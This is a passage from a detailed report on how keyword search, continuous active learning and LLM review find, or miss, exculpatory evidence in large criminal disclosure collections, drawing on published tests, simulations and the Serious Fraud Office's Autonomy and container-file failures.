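Published results soon go out of date. *Beyond the Bar* tested GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in early versions of Relativity's tool, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Keeling names the Relativity product in the Redgrave test but not the model behind it, so a buyer can't tell whether the current product uses the same one. Newer models may well score higher, but where people disagree about what is relevant, part of the measured error comes from the reference labels, and a better model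 can't remove it.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The main tests differ in almost everything that affects a score.

| Test | Documents | Whose decisions counted as correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and Maron, keyword search | Just under 40,000 from a lawsuit | The lawyers who made the requests | 20% | 79% |
| Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, two human teams | 5,000 from a merger inquiry | The teams where they agreed, a senior lawyer where they did not | 77% and 84% | 61% and 56% |
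| TREC 2009, five TAR reviews | 836,165 from Enron | The organisers' reviewers, with appeals to a senior lawyer | 77% | 85% |
| Redgrave, LLM alone | 45,004 about opioids | One Redgrave lawyer | 88% | 29% |
| Redgrave, ranking plus contract reviewers | The same 45,004 | The same lawyer | 64% | 39% |
| Keeling and colleagues, LLM alone | 1,600 from a real matter | Human reviewers | 89% | 85% |

In the two tests of the LLM working alone, recall was almost identical, but precision was 29% in one and 85% in the other. Differences in prevalence can produce a gap that large even if the software makes errors at the same rate, so precision needs particular care.

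The Redgrave sample had 73 relevant documents (7.3%) and 927 irrelevant ones. The LLM selected 64 of the relevant documents and about 160 (17%) of the irrelevant ones. If both rates were the same in a collection where half the documents are relevant, precision would be about 84%. In Dana's case, where 10,000 of the million documents are relevant, precision would be about 5%. The LLM would select about 180,000 documents, of which fewer than 9,000 would be relevant.

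This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a large collection often contains a lot of junk that is easy to reject. Still, a police force that expected 85% precision and received 180,000 documents would be tempted to raise the cut-off, which would lower recall.

Cormack and Grossman warn that the publicity around the opioid litigation may limit how far the Redgrave results apply to less famous cases. A language model's training data may have covered the companies, drugs and accusations, but it would have included nothing about Dana, her colleagues or their invoices. The Enron emails have been public for many years, so testing a current LLM on them would raise the same concern. Testing on confidential documents avoids this, but then outsiders can't check the labels.

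Many of the people publishing these measurements have a stake in one of the methods. Cormack and Grossman developed the versions of CAL that they recommend. Relativity helped evaluate early versions of its own tool for *Beyond the Bar*, and three of the five people who wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* work for the company. These interests don't make the results false. Redgrave gave its data to researchers who then disputed its headline claim, and such outside checking is a better safeguard than a declaration of independence. Many users would struggle to make such checks themselves. Butler (2026) writes in *When tools aren't enough* that many lawyers rely on vendors both to supply figures such as recall and to interpret them.

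### Does software beat reading everything?

For ordinary relevance in large collections, the evidence favours using software to choose what people read. Human teams miss many relevant documents even when they look at every document, while the best TAR reviews have found about three-quarters or more of the relevant documents after people read a few per cent of the collection. Software is also usually cheaper. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both services per document put LLM review in a lower price band than on-site review by lawyers.

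Practitioners are less sure about making software compulsory. The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) summarises a survey of 215 users of the English civil courts. Only 33% wanted to require TAR or AI above a set volume of documents, though some thought that large human teams might not match them for accuracy or cost. Keeling, who is enthusiastic about LLM review, conceded in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* that it was not yet an adequate full substitute for human review.

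The objection from criminal practice is that these tests count all relevant documents equally, and none measured recall for documents that help a defendant. If a review of Dana's million documents missed all 20 exculpatory ones, a test like Redgrave's would probably not reveal it, because a random sample of 1,000 documents would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

A defender of the software can reply that none of these studies measured how many exculpatory documents people miss either. Redgrave's contract reviewers saw 24 documents that the expert considered relevant and rejected them all. An officer could also use the hours that software saves to run another search after the first LLM review, with new instructions that describe possible alibis, other suspects and contradictions in the witnesses' accounts.

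These are good replies, but neither fully answers the objection. A tired reader has at least a small chance of noticing Dana's text about the costume, but nobody will notice it if it stays in the unread set. Different readers also make different mistakes, so a second person may notice what the first missed. Running the same software again with the same instructions will probably leave most of the same documents unread. New instructions would help more, but only if somebody thinks of the right thing to ask for.

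The weight of the objection depends on the size of the collection. In a case with millions of documents, the alternative may be a keyword search like those that found a fifth of the relevant documents in 1985. A single phone may hold few enough messages for one person to read them all. In the second stage of its TREC reviews, the Waterloo team read about 20 documents a minute, and at that speed one person could read 20,000 messages in about 17 hours, though someone reading that fast might not stop at a message about a child's costume.

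## Why can a search with high recall still miss evidence that helps the defendant?

Recall is calculated over all the relevant documents, so a review can miss all of a small group of them and still have high recall. In Dana's case, a review could miss all 20 exculpatory documents and have 90% recall, or even 99.8% if it missed nothing else. The figure that matters to Dana is the share of the exculpatory documents that the review found, which is its recall for that subgroup.

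A ranking leaves out the documents that least resemble those reviewers have already marked relevant, so the danger to Dana depends on how closely the exculpatory documents resemble the other relevant ones. If the software instead missed a tenth of the relevant documents at random, there would be a 27% chance of missing at least one of Dana's three messages, but practically no chance of missing all 20 exculpatory documents.

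### Why exculpatory documents may look different

Hartline and colleagues expect incriminating documents to have a lot in common. Emails about one crime may share a code word, mention the same places and pass between the same few people over a few weeks. Once a reviewer has labelled one, the software can find the others. Exculpatory documents have no such shared features. An alibi depends on where the defendant was, evidence against another suspect depends on what that person did, and a witness's bias may come from a quarrel years before the crime.

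Dana's three messages involve different people, dates and subjects. Only the finance director's email mentions invoices, so it ranked near the top of the list in the ten-document example. Hartline and colleagues left out cases where exculpatory documents closely overlap with inculpatory ones, because a search for evidence of guilt should find those anyway.

Incriminating documents are also likely to outnumber exculpatory ones, because investigators often seize the drives and accounts where they expect to find evidence of guilt.

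A reviewer who opens the right document may still miss its importance without knowing what the defence will argue. Suppose Dana once asked a colleague whether a supplier's prices were normal. That looks like office chat until her lawyer explains that she believed the invoices were genuine. Prosecutors can also fail to recognise evidence of guilt, although they at least know their own theory of the case. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (Roitblat, 2022) gives the example of lawyers who read many documents mentioning "chocolates" before they realise that the word was code for "bribe".

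### Simulating the problem

To see what these differences do to a search, Hartline and colleagues ran eleven simulations of CAL on artificial data. Each document is again a dot on a sheet of graph paper, and every data set has 1,600 dots. Of these, 500 are inculpatory and cluster around the point (1, 4). The rest vary:

| Data set | Exculpatory documents | Irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | 100 around (−4, −5) | 1,000 around (4, −4) |
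| Rare | 10 around (−5, −6) | 1,090 around (3, −3) |
| Inseparable | 100 around (−4, −1) | 1,000 around (0, 0) |
| Scattered | 100 in three groups, around (−4, −1), (0, −6) and (4, −2) | 1,000 around (0, 0) |

In the separable and rare sets, one straight line can separate the inculpatory and exculpatory dots from the irrelevant ones. In the inseparable set, a line can separate either group from the irrelevant dots, but no single line can separate both groups from them. In the scattered set, which Hartline and colleagues call "individually inseparable", the exculpatory dots lie on three sides of the irrelevant ones, so no line can separate even the exculpatory dots from them.

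Most of the simulations follow the CAL steps described earlier, use a linear classifier, and stop after several batches contain no positive documents.

Hartline and colleagues chose artificial data so they could trace each failure to its cause. With real case files and commercial software, they would have seen that a document was missing from the results but not necessarily why.

#### Labelling only the evidence of guilt

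The most serious failure occurred on the easiest data, in simulation S1, where the reviewer labelled only inculpatory documents as positive and the search did not find the exculpatory ones. When the reviewer labelled both kinds as positive in S2, the same software found both in the same data, though it found the exculpatory documents more slowly because there were fewer of them.

Hartline and colleagues call the S1 problem asymmetric labelling. The exculpatory dots are centred about 10.3 units from the centre of the inculpatory dots, further away than the irrelevant dots, which are at 8.5 units. A search for more documents like the inculpatory ones is therefore not steered toward the exculpatory ones.

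A negative label can also push similar documents down the list. Suppose a reviewer reads the request for Dana's password and marks it not relevant because it does not mention an invoice. Under the scoring rule in the earlier example, "password" would then have a weight of −1. If the IT desk had replied "New password sent", that reply would drop too, even though it would help show that someone else could use Dana's account.

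A prosecutor might fail to label a document as helpful to the defendant out of forgetfulness or because its significance is not obvious. In the United States, a search warrant may also restrict what investigators can look for.

#### Too few examples to start from

Labeling documents correctly doesn't help if the reviewer never sees the exculpatory ones. In S3, the software searched the rare data set for both kinds of document at once and found none of the ten exculpatory ones.

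The cause is the first batch. If it held 20 documents chosen at random from the 1,600, it would contain about six inculpatory ones on average and have an 88% chance of containing no exculpatory ones. With a first batch of 200, that chance would fall to about 26%. If the batch contained no exculpatory documents, the software would find more inculpatory ones and stop when they ran out. Hartline and colleagues do not report their batch size, so we know from their result that this failure can happen, but not how likely it is.

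S4 used separate searches for inculpatory and exculpatory documents, so the exculpatory search no longer ended just because the inculpatory one had finished. Once random selection had turned up the first exculpatory documents, that search quickly found the rest.

That speed depended on the ten exculpatory dots forming one tight cluster, so that finding one led to the others. In Dana's case, finding the password email would not help find the text about the costume. Her exculpatory documents are both rare and scattered, and none of the eleven simulations had documents like that.

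#### One line for two groups

S5 tested a combined search on the inseparable data, which pose a problem that Hartline and colleagues call incompatible classification. The software found all the inculpatory documents well before the exculpatory ones. At that point, a team could stop and miss most of the exculpatory documents, or continue and read many irrelevant ones.

Separating the irrelevant dots from both other groups at once is much harder than separating them from one. The centre of the irrelevant dots is about 4.1 units from the centre of each other group, but only 2.1 units from the straight line joining those two centres. A boundary halfway between the irrelevant dots and one group would put about 2% of each on the wrong side. A boundary parallel to the line joining the two centres, with both groups on the same side, would misplace about 14%.

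Running two searches, as in S7, solved the problem. Each search had its own boundary and stopping rule, and they found the two kinds of document about equally well. The exculpatory search finished first because it had fewer documents to find.

Hartline and colleagues had the two searches take turns so that they could be plotted as a single sequence of documents. Both began with the same chance of choosing the next document. Each time a search's choice turned out to be negative, that search's weight fell by a fixed proportion, which made it less likely to choose again. If each miss multiplied the weight by about 0.61, four misses in a row by the exculpatory search would cut its share of the choices from 50% to about 12%.

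This worked well for the comparison, but it would be risky in a real review. A search for a few unusual documents will often make poor selections at first, and the rule would then give it fewer chances to find them when it needs more. Running two searches with independent stopping rules avoids this problem.

#### Scattered exculpatory documents

In S8, even a separate search for exculpatory documents could not find them all in the scattered data without reviewers reading many irrelevant documents. The exculpatory documents fell into three groups that lay in different directions, and no single straight line could separate all three from the rest. Hartline and colleagues call this asymmetric classification, because a search for the inculpatory documents alone still works well.

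The difficulty comes from treating "helps the defence" as one category. Items within each of the three groups have more in common with each other than with items in the other two, so the natural next step is to run a separate search for each group, such as one for alibis, one for other suspects and one for a witness's inconsistent statements. Hartline and colleagues did not test this. Separate searches would require more reading and would work only for categories that somebody had thought of.

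### More flexible classifiers

The other approach is to let the software use more than one straight line. Hartline and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, multicalibration and support vector machines.

Predictions are calibrated if they are right on average. For example, about 30% of the documents that the software gives a 30% chance of being positive should be positive. Calibrated predictions can still be wrong for particular kinds of documents if the errors cancel out, as when the software rates invoice emails too high and family texts too low. Multicalibration requires the predictions to be right on average within many subgroups as well as overall.

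The method they adapted does this by dividing the collection into groups:

1. Start with all the documents in one group.
2. Look for a line that divides a group into two parts with clearly different shares of positive labels, and split the group there.
3. Repeat until no line makes enough difference. If there are too many groups, merge those with similar shares of positives.
4. Score each group by the share of its labelled documents that are positive, and read next from the group with the highest score.

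Different lines can therefore cut off the inculpatory and exculpatory documents. In S6, on the inseparable data, this method found the exculpatory documents before the inculpatory ones in a single combined search. It also required reading many irrelevant documents, perhaps because every document in a group has the same score, so the software can't put the best ones first.

S9 applied multicalibration to the scattered data. The method found the three exculpatory groups, but progress on them levelled off for a while as the inculpatory documents came in. A team watching only for new exculpatory documents might have stopped during that lull. Hartline and colleagues report that running multicalibration separately for exculpatory and inculpatory documents removed the lull, but they don't give details of that simulation.

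They also prove a limit on the method's error. Suppose the positive documents form k groups, and a straight line can separate each group from the negatives. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, ε, and sets the threshold for splitting a group to 4ε(1 − ε)/k. If the software then predicts the majority label in each final group, it will misclassify at most a fraction ε of the documents that people have labelled.

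This guarantee may not protect rare documents, because ε is another average. Suppose people had labelled all one million documents in Dana's case and ε was 1%. The guarantee would allow 10,000 errors, which could include all 20 exculpatory documents. Hartline and colleagues did not test multicalibration on the rare data set.

A support vector machine can solve the same problem by adding dimensions. Suppose exculpatory documents lie at the left end of a ruler, inculpatory ones at the right end and irrelevant ones in the middle. No single cut separates both ends from the middle. If the software plots each document's distance from the middle as height, both ends rise and one horizontal line separates them from the irrelevant documents. In S10 and S11, this method handled the inseparable and scattered data about as well as an ordinary classifier did the separable data in S2. It still found exculpatory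 documents more slowly than inculpatory ones.

### What the remedies would cost

From these results, Hartline and colleagues draw three recommendations for prosecutors:

- Run TAR separately for inculpatory documents and for Brady material.
- Label Brady material as positive, even where the law may forbid a separate search for it.
- Prefer software with flexible classifiers when buying review tools.

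They also want courts to hold prosecutors strictly liable for undisclosed Brady material that they possess, partly to encourage better searches.

The advice on labelling is the easiest to follow. When reviewers find an exculpatory document, they give it a label that helps the software look for more. Labelling is also useful under US law, because officers who copy a whole hard drive may take files that fall outside their warrant, and the Fourth Amendment may stop them from searching those files for exculpatory evidence. Hartline and colleagues argue that courts should at least let officers label any Brady material they come across while separating those files from the ones the warrant covers.

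A separate search is harder to judge. Hartline and colleagues think it takes little enough effort to adopt before anyone knows how common the problem is, and in S7 it needed no significant extra reading. But exculpatory documents made up 6% of that data set, compared with 0.002% of Dana's. A reviewer who opened her million documents in random order would read about 47,600, on average, before reaching the first exculpatory one. At one document a minute, that would take about 21 working weeks.

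Starting with a description of what the search is for makes more sense. Cormack and Grossman showed in 2015 that CAL can start from one written description, so a prosecutor could write a short imaginary message about Dana being somewhere else that day, and the software could compare the documents with it. The result would depend on how well the prosecutor guessed the wording of the real message.

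The separate search also needs a stopping rule that doesn't end it too early. Suppose it began with random batches of 100 documents and stopped after five batches with no positives. In Dana's case, there would be a 99% chance of stopping before a reviewer saw any exculpatory documents. A report that someone had run a separate search would therefore be of little use unless it included how the search began and when it stopped.

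### Would real documents behave this way?

Hartline and colleagues simulated these failures without using real case files or commercial review tools. They expect the same patterns to occur in some real cases but do not estimate how often. Their work is best read as evidence of how CAL can fail.

Some of these failures are probably less common in practice than in two-dimensional examples. Real classifiers use thousands of dimensions, which makes it much easier to find a boundary that fits all the labelled documents. For this reason, Hartline and colleagues say they are least sure about incompatible and asymmetric classification. They add that separate searches will help less if the software can already separate the data.

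They are more confident that labelling and rarity will remain problems, and the way a classifier learns supports this view. With thousands of dimensions, the software can record that "costume" matters, but it learns this only from a labelled document that contains the word or others that occur with it. If the reviewer has seen no such document, a more flexible boundary doesn't help, because there is no example to fit it to.

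Hartline and colleagues also argue that they have covered every case by studying both separable and inseparable data. This covers the possible geometries, but finding exculpatory documents also depends on how rare they are and whether reviewers recognise them. The simulated reviewer recognised every exculpatory document it saw, but a prosecutor may not, and then a separate search will fail even if the software ranks the right message first.

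### Evidence that CAL finds the subgroups too

Text-search researchers Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen had already described a similar failure, the "missed cluster effect", in which active learning overlooks whole groups of relevant documents. They were writing about software that selects for labeling the documents it is least certain about, not about CAL.

*Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) offers more encouraging evidence on CAL. In simulations, CAL reached high recall for each facet of a topic. The paper concludes that this should ease the concern that high overall recall might hide low recall for identifiable categories.

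A larger test followed at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016) describes searches of 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's eight years as governor of Florida. The searches covered 34 topics, including the 2000 election recount and the regulation of billboards. Assessors marked the relevant emails, sorted them into 348 subtopics of their own choosing and flagged the important ones.

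The organisers' baseline CAL program stopped once the irrelevant emails it had selected exceeded 1,000 plus half the number of relevant ones. By then its average recall was 94.5% for all relevant emails, 94.6% across the subtopics and 96.7% for the important emails. Two commercial teams that relied more on manual searching averaged 71% and 74% recall across the subtopics.

This is the best evidence against the claim that CAL generally neglects unusual material, and it comes from real text. But it does not test Dana's problem, for three reasons.

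The assessors had already decided that every subtopic was relevant, and the program received the correct label for each email immediately after selecting it. This matches S2, where the reviewer labelled both kinds as positive. If a prosecutor labels only evidence of guilt as positive, the situation matches S1.

The subtopics also belonged to one named subject. For the billboards topic, assessors had instructions to treat different legislative efforts as separate categories. Emails about all of those efforts would probably still mention billboards, whereas a text about a child's costume has no such connection with invoices.

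The 94.6% figure is an average over subtopics, so a search could miss 18 of the 348 completely and still reach it, though nothing in the published results suggests that this happened. The assessors also judged only emails that searches and machine learning had found, so an unusual email that none of those methods found would not count as a miss. The organisers tested for this bias on collections that other people had labelled independently and found similar overall results, but they did not use those collections to test recall by subtopic.

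#### Does it matter if the same fact appears elsewhere?

Roitblat defends incomplete searches on different grounds. He argues that a lawyer needs the information in the documents, and that several documents often contain the same information. A review can therefore miss many documents without missing any facts.

He compares the problem to collecting a full set of trading cards. After opening enough packs, a collector has probably seen every card, even if most of the packs in the shop are still unopened. To test the idea, he took nearly 12 million web pages sorted into 64 topics and shuffled them 2,000 times. In 95% of the trials, the first 18% of the pages included every topic.

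Another test used several thousand messages that researchers had classified for prejudice. In *Is there something I'm missing?*, Roitblat (2020) trained software to find the prejudiced messages, then looked for topics that occurred only among those it missed and found none. His 2022 account of the test gives recall of about 80%, both with CAL and with another method.

Roitblat uses this reasoning to calculate that at 80% recall there is less than a 3% chance that the missed documents contain a new topic. Suppose a review has found 50,000 relevant documents and missed 12,500. A topic that appears in 0.006% of relevant documents would have a 5% chance of being absent from the 50,000 found and a 53% chance of appearing at least once among the 12,500 missed. Multiplying the two gives a 2.6% chance that both happen.

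But a topic that common would appear in about four of the 62,500 relevant documents. If a fact appears in only one document, and the review misses documents at random, the chance of losing it at 80% recall is 20%. The chance falls to 4% if the fact appears in two documents and 0.8% if it appears in three. The argument is therefore strong for a company's pricing policy, which dozens of emails may discuss, but weak for the only text that shows where Dana was.

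Roitblat acknowledges some of these limits. In *FOMO* (2021), an earlier paper on the same analysis, he notes that specific facts are likely to be rarer than general topics and that a search can still miss one. He also excludes documents whose importance nobody recognised, like the ones about chocolates. His analysis relies on CAL finding topics in a nearly random order, as he reports it did in his own data. In S1 and S3, the order was far from random because the software had learned to prioritise other documents.

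### Would an LLM avoid these failures?

Rarity should be less of a problem in LLM review, because it doesn't depend on similar labelled examples. The model also doesn't have to separate every kind of exculpatory document from the rest with a single linear boundary. Both are reasons to expect better recall for exculpatory documents, but the Redgrave test that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed did not measure recall for those documents.

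The model's instructions can have the same problem as the labels. If they ask only for evidence that Dana approved false invoices, a model that follows them correctly will reject the text about the costume. Adding "or anything that helps the defence" would improve them, but the model would still have to know what the defence is, and Dana's own lawyer is best placed to describe it.

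## What has gone wrong in real prosecutions?

In two prosecutions by the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), the office's review system missed relevant documents, and both prosecutions ended without a trial. In the first case, searches skipped words next to certain punctuation marks. In the second, the system had failed to unpack some files. Machine learning did not cause either problem.

### "Because of the punctuation"

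The SFO adopted a review system called Autonomy Introspect in 2009. In October 2013 it began investigating whether the security company G4S had overcharged the government for electronic monitoring, and in July 2020 it charged three former G4S employees with fraud. The case team held several million documents and used search terms to decide which ones people would read.

As the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had set it up, the Autonomy search software treated six characters as part of any word they touched: the full stop, colon, forward slash, percentage sign, at sign and pound sign. A search for "bribe" could therefore miss a sentence ending in that word. In a 2025 response to a freedom of information request, the SFO explained that users could get around this by searching for "bribe*", which matched anything beginning with those five letters. A question mark in a search matched any single character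 except a colon.

The system returned a document if the word appeared at least once without one of these characters attached, so it was more likely to miss short messages than long reports. Suppose one in ten uses of a word comes directly before a full stop. A message that uses the word once has a 10% chance of being missed, while a report that uses it three times has a chance of about 0.1%. If Dana's colleague had written "Please send Dana's password.", a search for "password" would not have found the email.

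The SFO's internal guidance described the rule, but HM Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI) (2024), in *Serious Fraud Office - Disclosure*, found that some people who needed to know about the rule did not, and that those who did know had not foreseen the consequences.

Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a partner at the law firm Hickman & Rose, represented one of the three defendants, Richard Morris. In summer 2022 the SFO wrote to Morris's lawyers that it had originally missed an important document supporting his defence "because of the punctuation". According to Houssemayne du Boulay, the SFO did not explain in the letter what that meant. The SFO had also invited the defence to propose search terms but had not mentioned the rule, so those searches had the same fault.

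In September 2022 the judge found "flaws" in the original search terms, and the SFO had to run most of them again. The following month the SFO learned that an unrelated case team had not known about the rule either. That team's case went to trial, and the jury convicted one defendant.

The SFO ended its prosecution of Morris and his co-defendants on 10 March 2023 by offering no evidence. HMCPSI found no single cause. The team repeated its searches before the trial date, but by then it had too much other disclosure work left to do.

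Much of that work had nothing to do with Autonomy. English law required the SFO to list the relevant material on its internal drive. The SFO instead listed the whole drive as one item, with the subfolder names, and marked it as not disclosable. The drive contained documents about the agreement under which G4S itself had avoided prosecution, and some of them could have helped the defendants. The SFO had held these documents all along but did not disclose them until December 2022, a month before the trial was due to start.

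HMCPSI also counted ten appointments to the role of disclosure officer over the life of the case, and found no log of disclosure decisions for 2021, when the SFO made its first disclosure to the defence. The defendants' formal statements of their case arrived that June and led to much more searching, and the schedules of unused material grew from 27,350 documents to more than 62,000. HMCPSI thought many of the defence requests had been fairly predictable, but noted that the defence had engaged little before the law required it.

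### The replacement system and the old convictions

The SFO had bought a newer system, OpenText's Axcelerate, in 2018 and moved its cases across over several years. HMCPSI reported that Axcelerate did not treat punctuation in the same way as the older system. But in February 2025 Wagstaff disclosed, in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, that an "encoding issue" had affected how some words appeared in documents loaded into Axcelerate. Computers store letters as numbers, and software that uses the wrong table to convert them back will show the wrong letters, so a search for the correct spelling can fail. SFO staff noticed the fault themselves, took some months to correct it, and told the affected defendants in current court cases.

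Wagstaff, then the SFO's interim director of legal services, also announced that the office was checking old cases in which it had used Autonomy. It eventually identified 66 that had ended in convictions. The review had three stages:

1. A reviewer looked for records showing whether the case team had allowed for the punctuation rule. If the records mentioned the rule, or said that the team had followed the written guidance, the review would probably end there.
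2. If the records left the matter unclear, the reviewer examined more of them and, where possible, spoke to staff who had worked on the case.
3. If the answer was still unclear, or the team had not known about the rule, a senior lawyer decided whether further enquiries were needed. These could include repeating some of the searches.

By mid-2025 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had repeated searches in four cases, all of which had led to prison sentences. The corrected searches returned 23,648 additional items, according to a second freedom of information answer from the SFO. The SFO reviewed them using what it called "tailored approaches" and found nothing that might cast doubt on a conviction. At that point it had not disclosed any additional documents to defence teams as part of the review.

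### The files that nobody unpacked

In late 2025, the SFO was preparing to try two former London Mining executives and a consultant, Ariel Armon, over alleged bribes in Sierra Leone. It then found that Autonomy had failed to process more than 40 container files, a category that includes exported Outlook mailboxes, and that nobody had gone back to process them. The files held about 600,000 items, of which 19,000 needed to be reviewed for disclosure, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026).

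The SFO told the court that it could not be ready for trial, and on 12 February 2026 it offered no evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Mining Executives Fraud Charges Dropped After SFO Case Collapses* (2026) reports that the accused blamed disclosure failures. The SFO gave the Law Gazette a broader explanation, citing delays to the trial and difficulties in obtaining and reviewing material, but also "challenges with witness evidence". The container files were therefore a serious problem, but they may not have been enough to end the case alone.

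On the same day, *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* (Luxton, 2026) announced a separate review of the roughly 20 past cases that the container fault might have affected.

Less than two years earlier, HMCPSI had called the SFO's arrangements for seizing, storing and processing material "clearly sound" and the risk of losing any "extremely low". Its inspectors had watched staff log new evidence and had tested the records of where older items were. Checks like these can confirm that the SFO still has a mailbox file, but not that the review system ever opened it.

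Ordinary quality checks on a review would not have helped either, because a sample drawn from the documents available for review could not have included anything in the unprocessed files. The punctuation fault was easier to detect because the missed documents were in the system. A sample of the documents that the searches had *not* returned might have contained "I have paid a bribe," although a sample of the search results would not have revealed the fault. To find a container failure, somebody has to compare the files that went into the system with the items that came out.

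### Has anyone been wrongly convicted?

The SFO finished reviewing the 66 cases in March 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 Annual Report*, and says it has found nothing that casts doubt on any past conviction. It repeated this finding in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, published that July.

Houssemayne du Boulay wants to know in how many of the 66 cases the SFO repeated the searches. He told Shahid, for a Law Gazette feature in May 2026, that the SFO had resisted repeating them in the reviews he knew about. A spokesperson replied that the SFO had corrected the search terms where it had needed to repeat searches. Both statements can be true, since the SFO decides when a repeat is needed.

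He is not a neutral observer, because he acted for defendants in both failed prosecutions, Morris in the first and Armon in the second, and still represents people whom the SFO prosecutes. But HMCPSI and the SFO's own answers support his account of the punctuation fault, and the four repeated searches make his question reasonable. People had gone to prison in all four cases, and across them the amended searches found more than 23,000 items that the original ones had not.

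The SFO's finding also does not settle whether it missed anything it should have disclosed. The usual English disclosure test applies only until a conviction. After that, the Supreme Court's decision in *R (Nunn) v Chief Constable of Suffolk* (2014) requires disclosure of something new that might give the defendant arguable grounds for saying the conviction was unsafe. A document that should have been disclosed before conviction can therefore fall outside the later test.

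That has now happened in at least one case, according to the SFO. *SFO Backs Conviction After Finding Undisclosed Material* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the office said on 27 March 2026 it had found material that it should have disclosed to a defendant before trial, but that the material did not undermine the conviction. *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software* (Coyle, 2026), published the same day, mentions reports that a convicted person might use evidence disclosed in the review in an appeal.

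There are respectable arguments for a limited review. In *Nunn*, the court said that current investigations should generally take priority for scarce resources. The SFO also points out that any search of millions of documents will miss some, including documents that would have hurt the defendant. HMCPSI similarly complained in 2024 that people expect search terms to work perfectly because they are used to searching a single Word document.

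These arguments justify not repeating every search in every case, but they don't make the results of a limited review any stronger. If the records show that a team put asterisks after its search terms, the punctuation rule probably did little damage. A note that the team followed the guidance is weaker evidence, because someone could have followed most of it and still left the asterisk off an important term.

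The SFO has kept the final decisions to itself, saying that the law does not allow an outside party to decide whether material casts doubt on a conviction. The Attorney General's Office and HMCPSI had input into the review, and prosecutors took advice from outside lawyers in some cases. A defendant who disagrees with the SFO's decision can turn to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. Hickman & Rose's *Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay interviewed about SFO disclosure problems at GIR Live* (2026) reports that Houssemayne du Boulay called for a fully independent review and for the number of documents missed in each case. Providing those numbers would take much less work than a new review, at least where the SFO has already repeated the searches.

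#### Developments since June 2026

In June 2026, two of the former London Mining executives failed to recover hundreds of thousands of pounds in legal costs from the SFO (Crosby, 2026, *SFO Beats Mining Execs' Legal Costs Bid Over Dropped Probe*). The review of the 20 or so container-file cases was still going on when the SFO published its annual report in July.

Meanwhile, HMCPSI had returned to inspect the SFO's disclosure arrangements. Under the plan it published in March (HMCPSI, 2026), inspectors would interview staff who had experience of unpacking mailbox files, but would not examine case files or request documents. Such an inspection can find out whether staff understand the new procedures, but not whether any particular search was complete.

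An oversight body has since warned that the SFO has no reliable system for tracking confidential communications with lawyers, and that this poses a "significant risk" to cases, according to Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials*. The SFO has to keep this material away from its case teams until independent lawyers have checked it, so poor tracking could also delay the discovery of evidence that helps a defendant.

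### How the losses add up

The SFO's two faults occurred at different stages, and losses at different stages multiply. Suppose the material seized in Dana's case includes 10,000 relevant documents, and that each stage of the review performs fairly well:

| Stage | Share of relevant documents that get through | Number left | Number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 95% | 9,500 | 500 |
| Search terms | 90% | 8,550 | 950 |
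| Ranking | 90% | 7,695 | 855 |
| Recognition by a reader | 95% | 7,310 | 385 |

Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 73%. A team that measured only the ranking would report 90%. Even a perfect ranking would raise overall recall only to about 81%.

A message with no duplicate has a 73% chance of reaching someone who sees its importance. If Dana's three messages each had that chance independently, all three would get through only 39% of the time. Her chances may well be worse, since search terms and rankings designed to find evidence of guilt may not work as well on evidence of innocence. If the search terms and the ranking each let through only half of the exculpatory documents they received, overall recall for those documents would be about 23%.

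The London Mining files also show that losses may not be spread evenly. The unprocessed containers held more than 10,000 items each on average. When 95% of a collection is processed successfully, the missing material might be a few damaged files from across the collection or one person's entire mailbox. If that mailbox belonged to the colleague who asked for Dana's password, any other emails in it that pointed to that colleague would also be missing.

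### When people miss the evidence

A document can get through every technical stage and still not be disclosed. In December 2017, prosecutors in London dropped their case against Liam Allan, a student on trial for rape and sexual assault. The police had the complainant's phone data, which included more than 40,000 messages, but had not identified anything in it that they needed to disclose. A prosecuting barrister who had just taken over the case made sure that the defence received the data. Allan's barrister read the messages overnight and found some in which the complainant had asked Allan for casual sex, which contradicted the prosecution's case.

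Those messages were found because the person reading them knew what Allan's defence was. No software fault had hidden them, and at the Waterloo team's reading speed, one person could have read all 40,000 messages in about 33 hours.

The true share of honest mistakes may be higher than the 42% that McAward found in her 2025 study of *Brady* rulings, because honest mistakes may be harder to discover. When a prosecutor deliberately hides a document, at least one person knows it exists, and a police officer or witness may know too. If the document sits in an unprocessed file or an unread set, there may be nobody who could reveal it.

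The Allan case weakens any argument for returning to human review on the grounds that it is safe. It also makes the SFO's failures look less specific to computers. Houssemayne du Boulay writes that "the software was never the problem", and HMCPSI likewise blamed the punctuation fault on how people had set up and used Autonomy. In both accounts, the searches followed the system's rules, but the people relying on the results did not know those rules.

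None of these cases is an example of TAR or an LLM missing exculpatory evidence, so they don't show how often that happens, but they do suggest why it would be hard to notice. The SFO could correct the punctuation fault by adding an asterisk, then rerun the search to list the documents it had missed. The office now uses the TAR features in Axcelerate, which rank documents. If a classifier ranks Dana's alibi near the bottom, no equivalent correction is available because there is no faulty rule for an engineer to fix.

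## How can recall be checked, and what can a sample prove?

A review team can estimate its recall by reading a random sample of the documents the software left unread. In Dana's case, a sample of 3,000 would be enough to show that the review had found most of the relevant documents. But it would have only about a 6.5% chance of containing any of the 20 exculpatory documents, even if the review had missed all of them.

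### Three ways to estimate recall

A common check is the elusion test. Someone reads a random sample of the unread set, counts the relevant documents in it and scales up:

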